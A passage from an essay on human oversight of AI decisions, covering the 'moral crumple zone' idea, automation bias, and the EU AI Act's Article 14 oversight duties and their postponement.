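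Relying on an individual to oversee an automated system risks creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take control. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

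Someone who reviews an AI's decisions could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions a year from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and catches half of its errors. The reviewer will approve about 50 wrong decisions, and each will look careless to someone who examines only that decision. Bainbridge described the operator's job as "very boring but very responsible", and said it doesn't give operators the practice they need to handle the responsibility.

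The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

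The duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Before the duties take effect, regulators could ask providers to test overseers as the experiments do, with planted errors and realistic time limits, and to publish how many errors the overseers caught and how many correct answers they rejected. Awareness of automation bias would be a weak substitute, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice.
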